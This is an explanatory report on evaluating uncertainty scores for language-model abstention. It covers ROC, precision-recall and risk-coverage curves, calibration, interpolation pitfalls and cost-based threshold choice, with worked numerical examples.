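# Evaluating uncertainty scores for abstention with ROC and precision-recall curves at low false-positive rates

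## Uncertainty scores, thresholds and the four possible outcomes

In machine learning, abstention means withholding an answer that is likely to be wrong. A language model replies fluently to almost any question, including many that it gets wrong. A system built around the model can spare its users some of those errors by returning "I don't know" in place of doubtful answers. To do this, the system needs a threshold and an *uncertainty score*, a number attached to each answer that is higher when the model is less sure. The system gives the answers whose score is at or below the threshold and withholds the others.

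A perfect uncertainty score would rank every wrong answer above every correct one. Real scores do not, and researchers mostly compare them using two graphs, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve and the precision-recall curve. Both show how a system's treatment of correct and wrong answers changes as its threshold moves. Researchers used these curves in this way before chatbots existed. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) applied both to image and text classifiers, using the probability that the classifier assigned to its chosen label as the score.

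### One question and a threshold

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a medical question, "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug that targets the mutant protein KRAS G12C. Given identical instructions, a model sometimes correctly answers G12C and sometimes wrongly answers G12D, a different mutation.

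Suppose that the model's main answer is G12C, which is correct, and that the system then samples ten more answers, six of which are G12C and four G12D. One way to score this disagreement is to compute the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of the samples that give each distinct answer. A six-to-four split gives 0.67, a nine-to-one split gives 0.33, and ten identical answers give 0. If the system abstains when the score is above 0.5, it withholds a correct answer from the user. If the main answer had been G12D, with the same samples and threshold, abstaining would have prevented an error.

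In this arrangement, the decision to abstain lies outside the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, call this selective answering and contrast it with abstention training, in which the model itself learns when to decline. Moving the threshold takes a selective-answering system through every possible answer rate, which traces a curve. A model trained to abstain has a single answer rate, so it contributes only one point to a graph. When Zhang and colleagues retrained one such model with different rewards for abstaining, its answer rate barely changed.

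### Kinds of uncertainty score

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 uncertainty scores, and many more exist. Most belong to one of four families. Some papers instead use confidence scores, which are higher when the model is more sure. Negating a confidence score turns it into an uncertainty score.

The uncertainty scores that take the least compute use token probabilities. A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) includes the negative logarithm of that product among its baselines. A low probability may reflect uncertainty only about wording, since the model divides probability between phrasings such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

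Sampling-based scores measure how much repeated answers to the same question disagree. *Semantic entropy*, the best known of them, is the entropy from the Sotorasib example, except that Farquhar and colleagues first group the sampled answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. Sampling-based scores miss errors that the model repeats every time. In a pilot study with LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports ten identical outputs for about 12% of the hallucinations (the false answers under study).

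A system can also ask the model how confident it is. Stated confidence tends to be high whatever the question. According to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol states about 98% confidence and is right about 82% of the time. Stated confidence also depends on how the model is asked. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five verbal labels, and for a choice between answering and passing when a wrong answer lost points. The three responses hardly correlated (between −0.07 and 0.25). When a model had stated 90 or more, it still passed 26.8% of the time. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives some evidence that stated confidence predicts abstention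 better than it predicts correctness. A related method, P(True), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score.

The last family consists of *probes*, small classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is correct. A probe needs access to those activations and a set of answers already marked correct or wrong. It may also generalize poorly. The probe that Farquhar and colleagues tested did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than its test questions.

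Researchers disagree about which family of scores is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions about token probability and stated confidence, and finds that which score looks better can depend on the method of measurement, even when the answers are the same. The measurement therefore needs as much care as the scores, and it starts with counting the four possible outcomes.

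### The outcome table and its rates

A grader, usually a program or another model that compares each answer with a reference, marks it correct or wrong. (Graders make mistakes, which distort the curves in ways of their own.) The system, for its part, gives the answer or withholds it. That leaves four possible outcomes. Take a model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a threshold that lets 50 answers through, 45 of them correct:

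| | Given | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45 (true positives) | 15 (false negatives) | 60 |
| Wrong | 5 (false positives) | 35 (true negatives) | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

In the bracketed names, a correct answer is the *positive class*, the class the score is meant to identify, so a false positive is a wrong answer that the system gives. Six rates can be calculated from the table.

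| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | Correct answers as a share of all answers, before any abstention | 60/100 = 60% |
| True-positive rate (TPR), or recall | Share of all correct answers that the system gives | 45/60 = 75% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | Share of all wrong answers that the system gives | 5/40 = 12.5% |
| Precision | Share of given answers that are correct | 45/50 = 90% |
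| Coverage | Share of all questions that the system answers | 50/100 = 50% |
| Selective risk | Share of given answers that are wrong (one minus precision) | 5/50 = 10% |

The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR, and the precision-recall curve plots precision against TPR.

FPR and selective risk are easy to confuse, because both have the wrong answers that got through on top of the fraction. They differ in what they divide by. With *a* for base accuracy, the rates are tied together by

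coverage = *a* × TPR + (1 − *a*) × FPR, and precision = *a* × TPR / coverage.

If a weaker model is right on only 20 of 100 questions, and the same score and threshold still give a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 12.5%, the system gives 15 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. Precision falls from 90% to 60% and selective risk quadruples to 40%, even though the score separates correct from wrong answers as well as before. A user therefore cannot tell from the FPR alone how often the answers shown are wrong.

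Error figures also mean little without coverage. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of all questions, the first model answers 0.05% wrongly and 4.95% correctly, while the second answers 8% wrongly and 72% correctly. Neither set of figures shows which model abstains better, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, and withholding answers at random would also reduce the number of errors.

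### Two labelling conventions

About half the literature labels the table the other way round. When the task is to detect errors, it is natural to make wrong answers the positive class. A true positive is then a wrong answer that the system withholds, and a false positive, or false alarm, is a correct answer that it withholds. Farquhar et al. and Agnimo et al. follow this *error-detection convention*. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli et al., 2026), a survey of the field, treats correct answers as positive, and Hendrycks and Gimpel report results both ways.

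For the two rates on the ROC curve, one minus the TPR is the error-detection FPR, and one minus the FPR is the error-detection TPR. In the example, the system withholds 15 of 60 correct answers, so the TPR is 75% and the error-detection FPR is 25%. It withholds 35 of 40 wrong answers, so the FPR is 12.5% and the error-detection TPR is 87.5%.

| What the rate counts | Correct answer positive | Wrong answer positive | In the example |
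|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers given, of all correct | TPR | 1 − FPR | 75% |
| Wrong answers given, of all wrong | FPR | 1 − TPR | 12.5% |
| Correct answers among those given | Precision | Negative predictive value | 90% |
| Wrong answers among those withheld | Negative predictive value | Precision | 70% |

Precision cannot be converted by subtraction, as the last two rows show. One precision covers the flagged answers and the other covers the answers that pass, so converting between them also requires the base accuracy. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), the detector flags 56.9% of wrong answers and 29.7% of correct ones at one threshold, with a precision of 85.2%. With correct answers as the positive class, this is an FPR of 43.1% and a TPR of 70.3%. The test set has three wrong answers for every correct one, so precision among the answers that pass is about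 35%. The 85.2% depends heavily on the large share of wrong answers, since flagging at random would already give 75%.

Swapping which label counts as positive can greatly change the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), but it doesn't change the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer has lower uncertainty than a random wrong one, while AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, had an AUROC of 93% under either labelling. Its AUPRC was 100%, after rounding, with correct answers positive and 43% with errors positive. The 43% is arguably more impressive, because a random score would have had an AUPRC of 95% with correct answers positive and only 5% with errors positive.

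The phrase "low false-positive rate" (FPR) is easy to misread because its meaning depends on which class is positive. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) test detectors of hallucinated answers, meaning answers that a source text does not support, at an FPR of at most 1%. Their positive class is the hallucination, so at least 99% of faithful answers must get through. Under this limit, one fine-tuned detector catches 35.4% of hallucinations on average. If faithful answers are the positive class instead, the same result is a true-positive rate of at least 99% and an FPR of 64.6%, since most hallucinations reach the user. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, likewise examine the part of the curve where the system flags at most 20% of correct answers, which they say matters "when abstention is expensive".

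Both choices suit their purpose, since a false alarm in Chegini and colleagues' setup leads to the needless regeneration of a good answer. When the more serious error is letting a wrong answer through, the opposite end of the curve matters. With correct answers as the positive class, that end is the left edge of the ROC curve, the *low-FPR region*, where the system withholds almost all wrong answers and the curve shows how many correct ones it can still give. From here on, this report treats correct answers as the positive class and converts results that use the error-detection convention.

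### Ranking and calibration

Uncertainty scores can be judged on *ranking* (also called discrimination) and *calibration*, which are largely independent. A score ranks well if correct answers tend to have lower uncertainty than wrong ones. When the score takes the form of a probability, it is well calibrated if that probability matches how often the model is right, so that 90% of the answers given 90% confidence are correct.

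ROC and precision-recall curves test only how well a score ranks answers. Every point on them comes from counting the correct and wrong answers on each side of a threshold. Halving all the scores and the threshold keeps the same answers on each side, so neither curve changes. The same is true of any other change that preserves the order of the scores. Many scores, such as the 0.67 in the Sotorasib example, are not probabilities, but the curves can still compare them with scores that are. In Liang and colleagues' survey, 81 of the 146 papers that judge scores against correctness report only ranking measures.

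The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that attaches its overall accuracy to every answer has an ECE of zero. Such a score is useless for abstention. In the example above, all 100 answers would get "60%", so any threshold would either give them all or withhold them all.

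Real models come close to this. On questions about tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports nearly the same ECE for the stated confidence of GPT-4o (0.234) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.235). But the AUROC was 0.522 for GPT-4o, barely better than chance, and 0.812 for Gemini. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues found that stated confidence had about half the calibration error of agreement among sampled answers, but also about half its ability to separate correct answers from wrong ones. The calibration error of stated confidence was low because it stayed close to the average accuracy.

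Calibration still matters to anyone who chooses a threshold by its face value. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had the model Qwen3-14B answer trivia questions and replaced an answer with "IDK" unless its P(True) score exceeded a requested confidence of 0.65 or, in a second run, 0.85. They then recalibrated the score with a formula that kept the answers in the same order, so the ROC curve and its AUROC of 0.779 did not change. But the two thresholds now corresponded to different points on the curve. Average coverage at those thresholds dropped from 71.0% to 20.2%, and selective risk from 35.7% to 23.0%. At 0.85, the recalibrated system answered only two of 2,000 questions.

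## How the curves are built from one ranked list

To draw a ROC curve, an evaluator runs the model on a set of questions, marks each answer correct or wrong, and sorts the answers from least to most uncertain. The threshold starts below the lowest score, so that the system withholds every answer, and then rises past one answer at a time. After each step, the evaluator counts the correct and wrong answers that the system now gives. These two counts determine a point on the ROC curve, the precision-recall curve, and the *risk-coverage curve*, which plots selective risk against coverage.

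Suppose that there are 1,000 questions, that the model gets 600 right and 400 wrong, and that the five answers with the lowest uncertainty are correct, correct, wrong, correct and correct. The first five steps are then:

| Answer added | Mark | FPR | TPR (recall) | Precision | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Correct | 0% | 0.17% | 100% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 2nd | Correct | 0% | 0.33% | 100% | 0.2% | 0% |
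| 3rd | Wrong | 0.25% | 0.33% | 66.7% | 0.3% | 33.3% |
| 4th | Correct | 0.25% | 0.50% | 75% | 0.4% | 25% |
| 5th | Correct | 0.25% | 0.67% | 80% | 0.5% | 20% |

Each correct answer moves the ROC curve up by 1/600 and each wrong one moves it right by 1/400. The result is a staircase from (0, 0), where the system gives nothing, to (1, 1), where it gives everything. The precision-recall curve is more jagged. A wrong answer lowers precision and leaves recall where it was, and the next correct answer raises both, which gives the raw curve the saw-toothed look that *Information Retrieval on the web and its evaluation* (2012) illustrates. On the risk-coverage curve every answer moves the point to the right by the same amount, 1/*N* for *N* answers, as Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, point out. (All this assumes that no two answers have the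 same score. Tied answers enter together, in one larger step.)

A program can sort the list once and keep running totals instead of recounting the list at every threshold. This reduces the work from the order of *n*² operations to the order of *n* ln *n*, according to *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025).

A perfect score would rank all 600 correct answers first. Its ROC curve would go up the left edge to (0, 1) and then run along the top. Precision would stay at 100% until recall reached 100%. Selective risk would stay at zero until coverage reached 60%, after which only wrong answers would remain to be added.

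The choice among the three graphs depends largely on a paper's field. Papers on selective classification, where a classifier may decline to label an input, tend to use the risk-coverage curve. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes this curve as specifying the classifier's entire performance profile. Some papers plot accuracy against the share of inputs rejected. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) notes that these accuracy-rejection curves correspond directly to risk-coverage curves, with both axes reversed.

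### Score A and Score B

Two invented uncertainty scores, Score A and Score B, rank the same 1,000 answers differently. Score A's ROC curve passes through the (FPR, TPR) points (0.01, 0.05), (0.10, 0.60) and (0.50, 0.95). Score B's passes through (0.01, 0.40), (0.10, 0.55) and (0.50, 0.80). Both curves start at (0, 0) and end at (1, 1), with straight lines between the points instead of the small steps a real list would produce. Multiplying each FPR by 400 and each TPR by 600 gives the numbers of false and true positives, from which the other rates can be calculated.

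| Score | FPR | TPR (recall) | Wrong given | Correct given | Coverage | Precision | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 5% | 4 | 30 | 3.4% | 88.2% | 11.8% |
| A | 10% | 60% | 40 | 360 | 40.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| A | 50% | 95% | 200 | 570 | 77.0% | 74.0% | 26.0% |
| B | 1% | 40% | 4 | 240 | 24.4% | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| B | 10% | 55% | 40 | 330 | 37.0% | 89.2% | 10.8% |
| B | 50% | 80% | 200 | 480 | 68.0% | 70.6% | 29.4% |
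| Both | 100% | 100% | 400 | 600 | 100% | 60.0% | 40.0% |

If the system may give only four wrong answers, it can give 240 correct ones with Score B but only 30 with Score A. If it may give 200 wrong answers, it can give 570 correct ones with Score A and 480 with Score B.

The area under a ROC curve made of straight lines is a sum of trapezoids, each as wide as the gap in FPR between two points and as high as the average of their TPRs. For Score A:

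0.01 × 0.025 + 0.09 × 0.325 + 0.40 × 0.775 + 0.50 × 0.975 = 0.827.

For Score B:

0.01 × 0.20 + 0.09 × 0.475 + 0.40 × 0.675 + 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.765.

This area is also the chance that a random correct answer has lower uncertainty than a random wrong one. Each wrong answer adds a column 1/400 wide to the staircase, and the column's height is the share of correct answers ranked ahead of that wrong answer. The total area is therefore the share of pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer, that are ordered correctly. There are 600 × 400 = 240,000 such pairs. Score A orders 198,480 of them correctly and Score B 183,540.

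Score A has the higher AUROC, although it does far worse than Score B at the strictest threshold in the table. Score B is better on some other summary measures.

### Converting one curve into another

The counts in the table came from multiplying rates by class sizes, and the same step explains the earlier formulas for coverage and precision. Write π for base accuracy (formerly *a*). Out of *n* answers, a threshold lets through π·TPR·*n* correct ones and (1 − π)·FPR·*n* wrong ones. Adding the two and dividing by *n* gives

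coverage = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR,

and dividing the correct answers given by all the answers given yields

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, derives the second formula from Bayes' rule, as the probability that an answer is correct given that it passed the threshold, and also writes it as

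precision = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π)/π) × (FPR/TPR)).

In this form, the threshold affects precision only through the ratio of FPR to TPR. All points on a straight line through the origin of the ROC graph therefore have the same precision, and a steeper line means higher precision. Score A's first point lies on a line of slope 5 and its second on a line of slope 6, so its precision rises from 88.2% to 90.0% as the system gives more answers. Score B's first point lies on a line of slope 40.

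The formulas also run backwards. Starting from the risk-coverage curve,

TPR = coverage × (1 − selective risk) / π, and FPR = coverage × selective risk / (1 − π).

Score B's first point has a coverage of 24.4% and a selective risk of 1.64%, so its FPR is 0.244 × 0.0164 / 0.4 ≈ 1%.

So for one fixed set of marked answers, the ROC, precision-recall and risk-coverage curves hold the same information, with one exception. Davis and Goadrich (2006) proved in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* that a ROC curve and the matching precision-recall curve contain exactly the same outcome tables, except where recall is zero. If the system has given only wrong answers so far, precision and recall are both zero whether there are two wrong answers or twenty, so the precision-recall point is the same. The risk-coverage curve distinguishes these cases because coverage shows how many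 answers the system has given.

Computing precision from a ROC curve requires π, which the curve does not contain. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) warns about this and gives an example with about one positive for every hundred negatives. At that ratio, about half the alarms are false even if a detector finds every positive at an FPR of 1%.

Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, tested the formula on synthetic data. Williams trained a classifier, measured it on 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives, and used the formula to predict its precision-recall curve for a test set with only 500 positives. The predicted and measured curves agreed closely. This was a favourable test because the two sets differed only in their mix of classes. A harder set of questions usually changes how uncertain a language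 model is as well as how often it is right, so the ROC curve changes too.

### When one curve lies above another

One curve *dominates* another if it is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere. Davis and Goadrich proved that, for a fixed number of correct and wrong answers, one curve dominates another in ROC space exactly when it dominates in precision-recall space. This follows from the last formula for precision. At any given recall, both scores have the same TPR, so the score with the lower FPR has the higher precision, and vice versa.

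The same rule holds for the risk-coverage curve. Suppose we accept 300 answers with each of two scores, and the 300 from the dominated score include more correct ones. They would then include fewer wrong ones, so the dominated score's point would lie above and to the left of the other's ROC curve, which contradicts dominance.

When one score dominates, the choice of graph therefore cannot change which score is better. Neither Score A nor Score B dominates, so they are harder to compare. Their ROC curves cross at an FPR of 8.9% and a TPR of 53.1%, where about 354 answers are accepted under either score and about 10% of those are wrong. The same crossing appears on the precision-recall curve at a recall of 53.1% and a precision of 90.0%, and on the risk-coverage curve at a coverage of 35.4%. On all three graphs, Score B is better to the left of the crossing and Score A is better to the right,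 which Sameni calls local dominance.

When two curves cross, the one with the higher AUROC can have the lower AUPRC. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives in which the first curve has a lower AUROC than the second, 0.813 against 0.875, but a much higher AUPRC, 0.514 against 0.038. The ranked list behind the first curve has over half of the positives near the top, unlike the list behind the second. With so many negatives, even a small increase in FPR adds enough false positives to far outnumber the true positives, so precision is high only near the top of the list.

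The theorem requires both scores to rank the same answers, and comparisons of abstention methods do not always meet that condition. A prompt that asks for a confidence figure may change the answers, and a comparison between two models involves different answers. Suppose a second model has a base accuracy of 90% and a score that orders its answers at random. Its ROC curve is the diagonal, which lies below Score A's curve everywhere between the two ends. Its precision is about 90% at every recall, a level Score A reaches at one point and never exceeds. The random score has the better precision-recall curve despite its worse ROC curve because the second model makes fewer errors.

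### Joining the points

A published curve often rests on a limited number of thresholds, so the points between them have to be interpolated. On a ROC graph, neighboring points are joined by a straight line. Davis and Goadrich explain that a system can reach any point on that line by tossing a weighted coin for each question to choose between the two thresholds. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (Pic, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on weather forecasts, gives the algebra. The expected counts in the outcome table are weighted averages of the counts at the two thresholds. FPR and TPR divide those counts by fixed class sizes, so they are weighted averages too.

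Precision divides by the number of answers given, which itself changes between the two thresholds. A straight line on the precision-recall graph is therefore wrong. Davis and Goadrich's correction is to interpolate the counts and compute precision afterwards. Let the two thresholds be 1 and 2, with TP₁ and TP₂ correct answers given and FP₁ and FP₂ wrong ones. The number of wrong answers that enter for each correct one is

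*s* = (FP₂ − FP₁) / (TP₂ − TP₁),

and after *x* more correct answers

precision = (TP₁ + *x*) / (TP₁ + *x* + FP₁ + *s·x*).

As recall rises from 60% to 95%, Score A's counts go from 360 correct and 40 wrong to 570 correct and 200 wrong, so *s* = 160/210 = 0.76.

| Recall | Correct given | Wrong given | Correct interpolation | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 360 | 40 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
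| 70% | 420 | 85.7 | 83.1% | 85.4% |
| 80% | 480 | 131.4 | 78.5% | 80.9% |
| 90% | 540 | 177.1 | 75.3% | 76.3% |
| 95% | 570 | 200 | 74.0% | 74.0% |

The straight line overstates precision by at most about 2.6 percentage points. Halfway along it, at a recall of 77.5%, the system gives 465 correct answers and 120 wrong ones, but the line implies only 102 wrong ones. A straight line overstates precision wherever precision is falling and slightly understates it where precision is rising, as in the earlier part of Score A's curve.

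Selective risk has the same changing denominator, so straight lines between points are also inaccurate on the risk-coverage graph. At 58.5% coverage, midway between the same two thresholds, Score A's selective risk is 20.5%, but a straight line gives 18.0%. The error hardly matters when the curve has a point for every answer, because neighbouring points are then very close.

The interpolation method matters a great deal when points on a precision-recall curve are far apart. Davis and Goadrich consider a curve built from one measured point, with a precision of 1 at a recall of 0.02, in a dataset of 433 positives and 56,164 negatives. Correct interpolation from that point to the end of the curve gives an AUPRC of 0.031, while a straight line gives 0.50.

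Some software still joins the points of a precision-recall curve incorrectly. In *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) used ten popular tools to compute the AUPRC of one classifier, which identified a type of immune cell. The classifier only sorted cells into "in" and "out", so the tools had to fill a long gap between points on the curve. They returned six different values, from 0.416 to 0.684. Joining the points with straight lines generally gave the highest values, and *average precision*, which joins them with steps, generally gave the lowest. In a contest to predict a complication of pregnancy, one of the 13 teams came first, tenth or last depending on the tool and its settings. Most of the tools agreed on AUROC, which does not have this interpolation problem. An AUPRC is therefore hard to interpret unless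 the paper names the software and method used to compute it, as Chen and colleagues recommend.

Randomly withholding answers can also improve on a measured curve. Suppose a system applies Score A's threshold for 40 wrong answers to a random tenth of the questions and withholds its answers to the rest. On average it gives 36 correct answers and 4 wrong ones, while Score A's own threshold for 4 wrong answers yields only 30 correct ones. This works because Score A's ROC curve dips there below the straight line from (0, 0) to (0.10, 0.60). Filling in every such dip gives the curve's *convex hull*, and converting the hull to precision and recall gives what Davis and Goadrich call the achievable precision-recall curve. According to *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023), a ROC curve without dips corresponds to precision that never rises as the system gives more answers.

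Pic and colleagues recommend the achievable curve for judging how well a forecast separates events from non-events. Choosing the hull's points on the test answers would unfairly improve the curve, because some dents are accidents of the sample. Davis and Goadrich recommend choosing the thresholds on separate tuning data and drawing the test curve at those thresholds, even if it still has dents. For Score A, using the hull raises TPR at an FPR of 1% only from 5% to 6%, compared with 40% for Score B.

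### Chance baselines

If a score ranks answers at random, correct and wrong answers are accepted at the same rate, on average, at every threshold. TPR then equals FPR, so the ROC curve is the diagonal and AUROC is 0.5 whatever the base accuracy.

A random score has equal TPR and FPR, so the formula for precision reduces to π, the base accuracy. The chance line on a precision-recall graph is therefore flat at π, and a random score has an AUPRC of π, or 0.6 in the worked example. On the risk-coverage graph, the chance line is flat at 1 − π, the overall error rate. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses this line as its baseline.

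The precision-recall curve always ends on the chance line, however good the score, because a system that answers everything has a precision equal to its base accuracy, π. *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms* (2018) derives a lower bound on the rest of the curve. Precision is at least π·TPR / (π·TPR + 1 − π), the value it takes when the score lets through all the wrong answers before the first correct one. With a base accuracy of 60%, the area under this worst possible curve is 0.39. AUPRC in the worked example therefore ranges from 0.39 to 1, with chance at 0.6, while AUROC always ranges from 0 to 1, with chance at 0.5.

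This makes AUPRC hard to compare between models or datasets. A value of 0.85 is well above chance for a model that is right 60% of the time, but worse than ranking the answers at random for a model that is right 90% of the time.

### Precision among the first few answers

The left end of a precision-recall curve is its least stable part. Before the system gives any answer, precision is zero divided by zero. After one answer it is either 0% or 100%, and after two it is 0%, 50% or 100%. Sameni shows that even with unlimited data the curve can start anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the base rate and on how the classes mix among the most extreme scores. Several tools start every curve at a recall of 0 and a precision of 1. Chen and colleagues list this among the practices that can inflate AUPRC or reverse the order of two classifiers. For Score A, it would produce a line falling from 100%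 to 88.2%, although the straight ROC segment from (0, 0) implies a constant precision of 88.2%.

One more wrong answer lowers precision more when the denominator is small. At Score A's strictest threshold in the table, it would lower precision from 30/34 to 30/35, a drop of 2.5 percentage points. At the loosest of the score's three intermediate thresholds, one more wrong answer among 770 would lower precision by 0.1 points. FPR would rise by 0.25 points in both cases, since its denominator is always 400.

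The order of those first 34 answers also matters. If the four wrong ones came last, precision would stay at 100% for 30 answers and then drop to 88.2%. If they came first, precision would start at 0% and climb to 88.2%. Both ROC curves pass through the point (0.01, 0.05), and their AUROCs differ by only 0.0005, while average precision differs by 0.014. Average precision is the sum of the precision just after each correct answer, divided by the number of correct answers.

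Chance alone produces large swings at this end. Ten answers drawn at random from the 1,000 are 60% correct on average, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for 400 answers. A curve that begins at 90% and settles towards 60% may therefore reflect only chance.

In information retrieval, the sawtooth shape of a precision-recall curve is usually smoothed by interpolation. The interpolated precision at a given recall is the highest precision measured at that recall or any higher one. For Score A, this would replace the 88.2% precision at 5% recall with 90.0%, the precision at 60% recall. A system could achieve 90.0% precision at 5% recall on average by using the threshold for 60% recall and withholding most of the accepted answers at random. But taking the maximum also selects points where precision is high by chance, so the interpolated curve can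 overstate how well the score would perform on new questions.

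## From the cost of a wrong answer to a point on the curve

Score A does better than Score B on one side of the point where their curves cross and worse on the other, so the choice between them depends on where on the curve the system will operate. That depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Suppose a correct answer gets +1 point, a wrong answer gets −λ, and abstaining gets 0. A wrong answer then cancels out one correct answer at λ = 1 and nine at λ = 9.

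### When an answer is worth giving

If an answer has a chance *q* of being right, giving it scores *q* − λ(1 − *q*) on average. Silence scores 0, so the system should answer only if

*q* > λ/(1 + λ).

The required chance is 50% at λ = 1, 75% at λ = 3, 90% at λ = 9 and 99% at λ = 99.

This is a form of Chow's rule. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best way for a pattern-recognition system to reject inputs it might misread. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) sets out a version in which each rejection has a fixed loss ε and the system should answer when the expected loss of answering is below ε. This version agrees with the rule above if every error has a loss of 1 and ε = 1/(1 + λ).

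Chow's rule depends only on whether the probability that an answer is correct falls above or below the cut-off. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that, with a cut-off of 80%, the decision is the same whether a label's probability is 88% or 96%. A score therefore doesn't have to be calibrated across its whole range, as long as it ranks answers well and the threshold is in the right place.

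Finding that place is harder. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The alternative is to choose the threshold from the ROC curve of a set of marked answers, by minimizing the total cost. According to the same paper, this is equivalent to Chow's rule in theory and has worked better on real datasets. (The paper deals with two-class classifiers, which need two thresholds. A system that only gives or withholds an answer needs one.)

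### The best point on the ROC curve

With the counts of correct and wrong answers from the previous section, the total score on *n* questions is

*n* × [π·TPR − λ(1 − π)·FPR].

All points with the same total lie on a straight line of slope λ(1 − π)/π. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* calls such lines iso-performance lines. The total rises as the line moves up and to the left, so the best threshold is at the point where the highest line still touches the ROC curve. If the curve is smooth and has no dents, its own slope at that point is also

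λ(1 − π)/π.

Raising the threshold is worthwhile up to this point on the curve. To the right of it, the penalty for the additional wrong answers exceeds the benefit of the additional correct ones.

The slope condition is Chow's rule in another form. A stretch of curve with slope *m* lets in *m*·π/(1 − π) correct answers for each wrong one, and setting that ratio equal to λ gives the slope above. In the worked example π/(1 − π) is 1.5, and each curve has four straight segments:

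| Score | Answers, least uncertain first | Correct | Wrong | ROC slope | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–34 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 88.2% |
| A | 35–400 | 330 | 36 | 6.1 | 90.2% |
| A | 401–770 | 210 | 160 | 0.88 | 56.8% |
| A | 771–1,000 | 30 | 200 | 0.1 | 13.0% |
| B | 1–244 | 240 | 4 | 40 | 98.4% |
| B | 245–370 | 90 | 36 | 1.7 | 71.4% |
| B | 371–680 | 150 | 160 | 0.63 | 48.4% |
| B | 681–1,000 | 120 | 200 | 0.4 | 37.5% |

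At λ = 1 the required chance is 50%, which corresponds to a slope of 0.67. With Score A the system should give the first 770 answers, which earn 570 − 200 = 370 points. With Score B it should stop after 370 answers, which earn 330 − 40 = 290 points. Answering everything would earn 200 points.

At λ = 9 the required chance is 90% and the slope is 6. With Score B the system should stop after 244 answers, which earn 240 − 9 × 4 = 204 points. With Score A the best total is 0, which the system could also get by never answering. The first 34 answers lose 6 points, the next 366 gain those 6 points back, and the group after that loses 1,230.

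The slope condition can pick the wrong point when a curve has dents, as score A's does. Its slope starts below 6 and then rises above it, so a system that checked only the first segment would stop at once. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* avoids this problem by searching only the convex hull for the best point. Score A's point at an FPR of 1% lies below the hull, so no value of λ makes it the best choice.

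At λ = 3.33, where the required chance is 77%, both scores yield about 227 points. Score A is at least as good at lower values of λ. Score B is better at higher values until λ reaches 60, where it yields nothing, like Score A.

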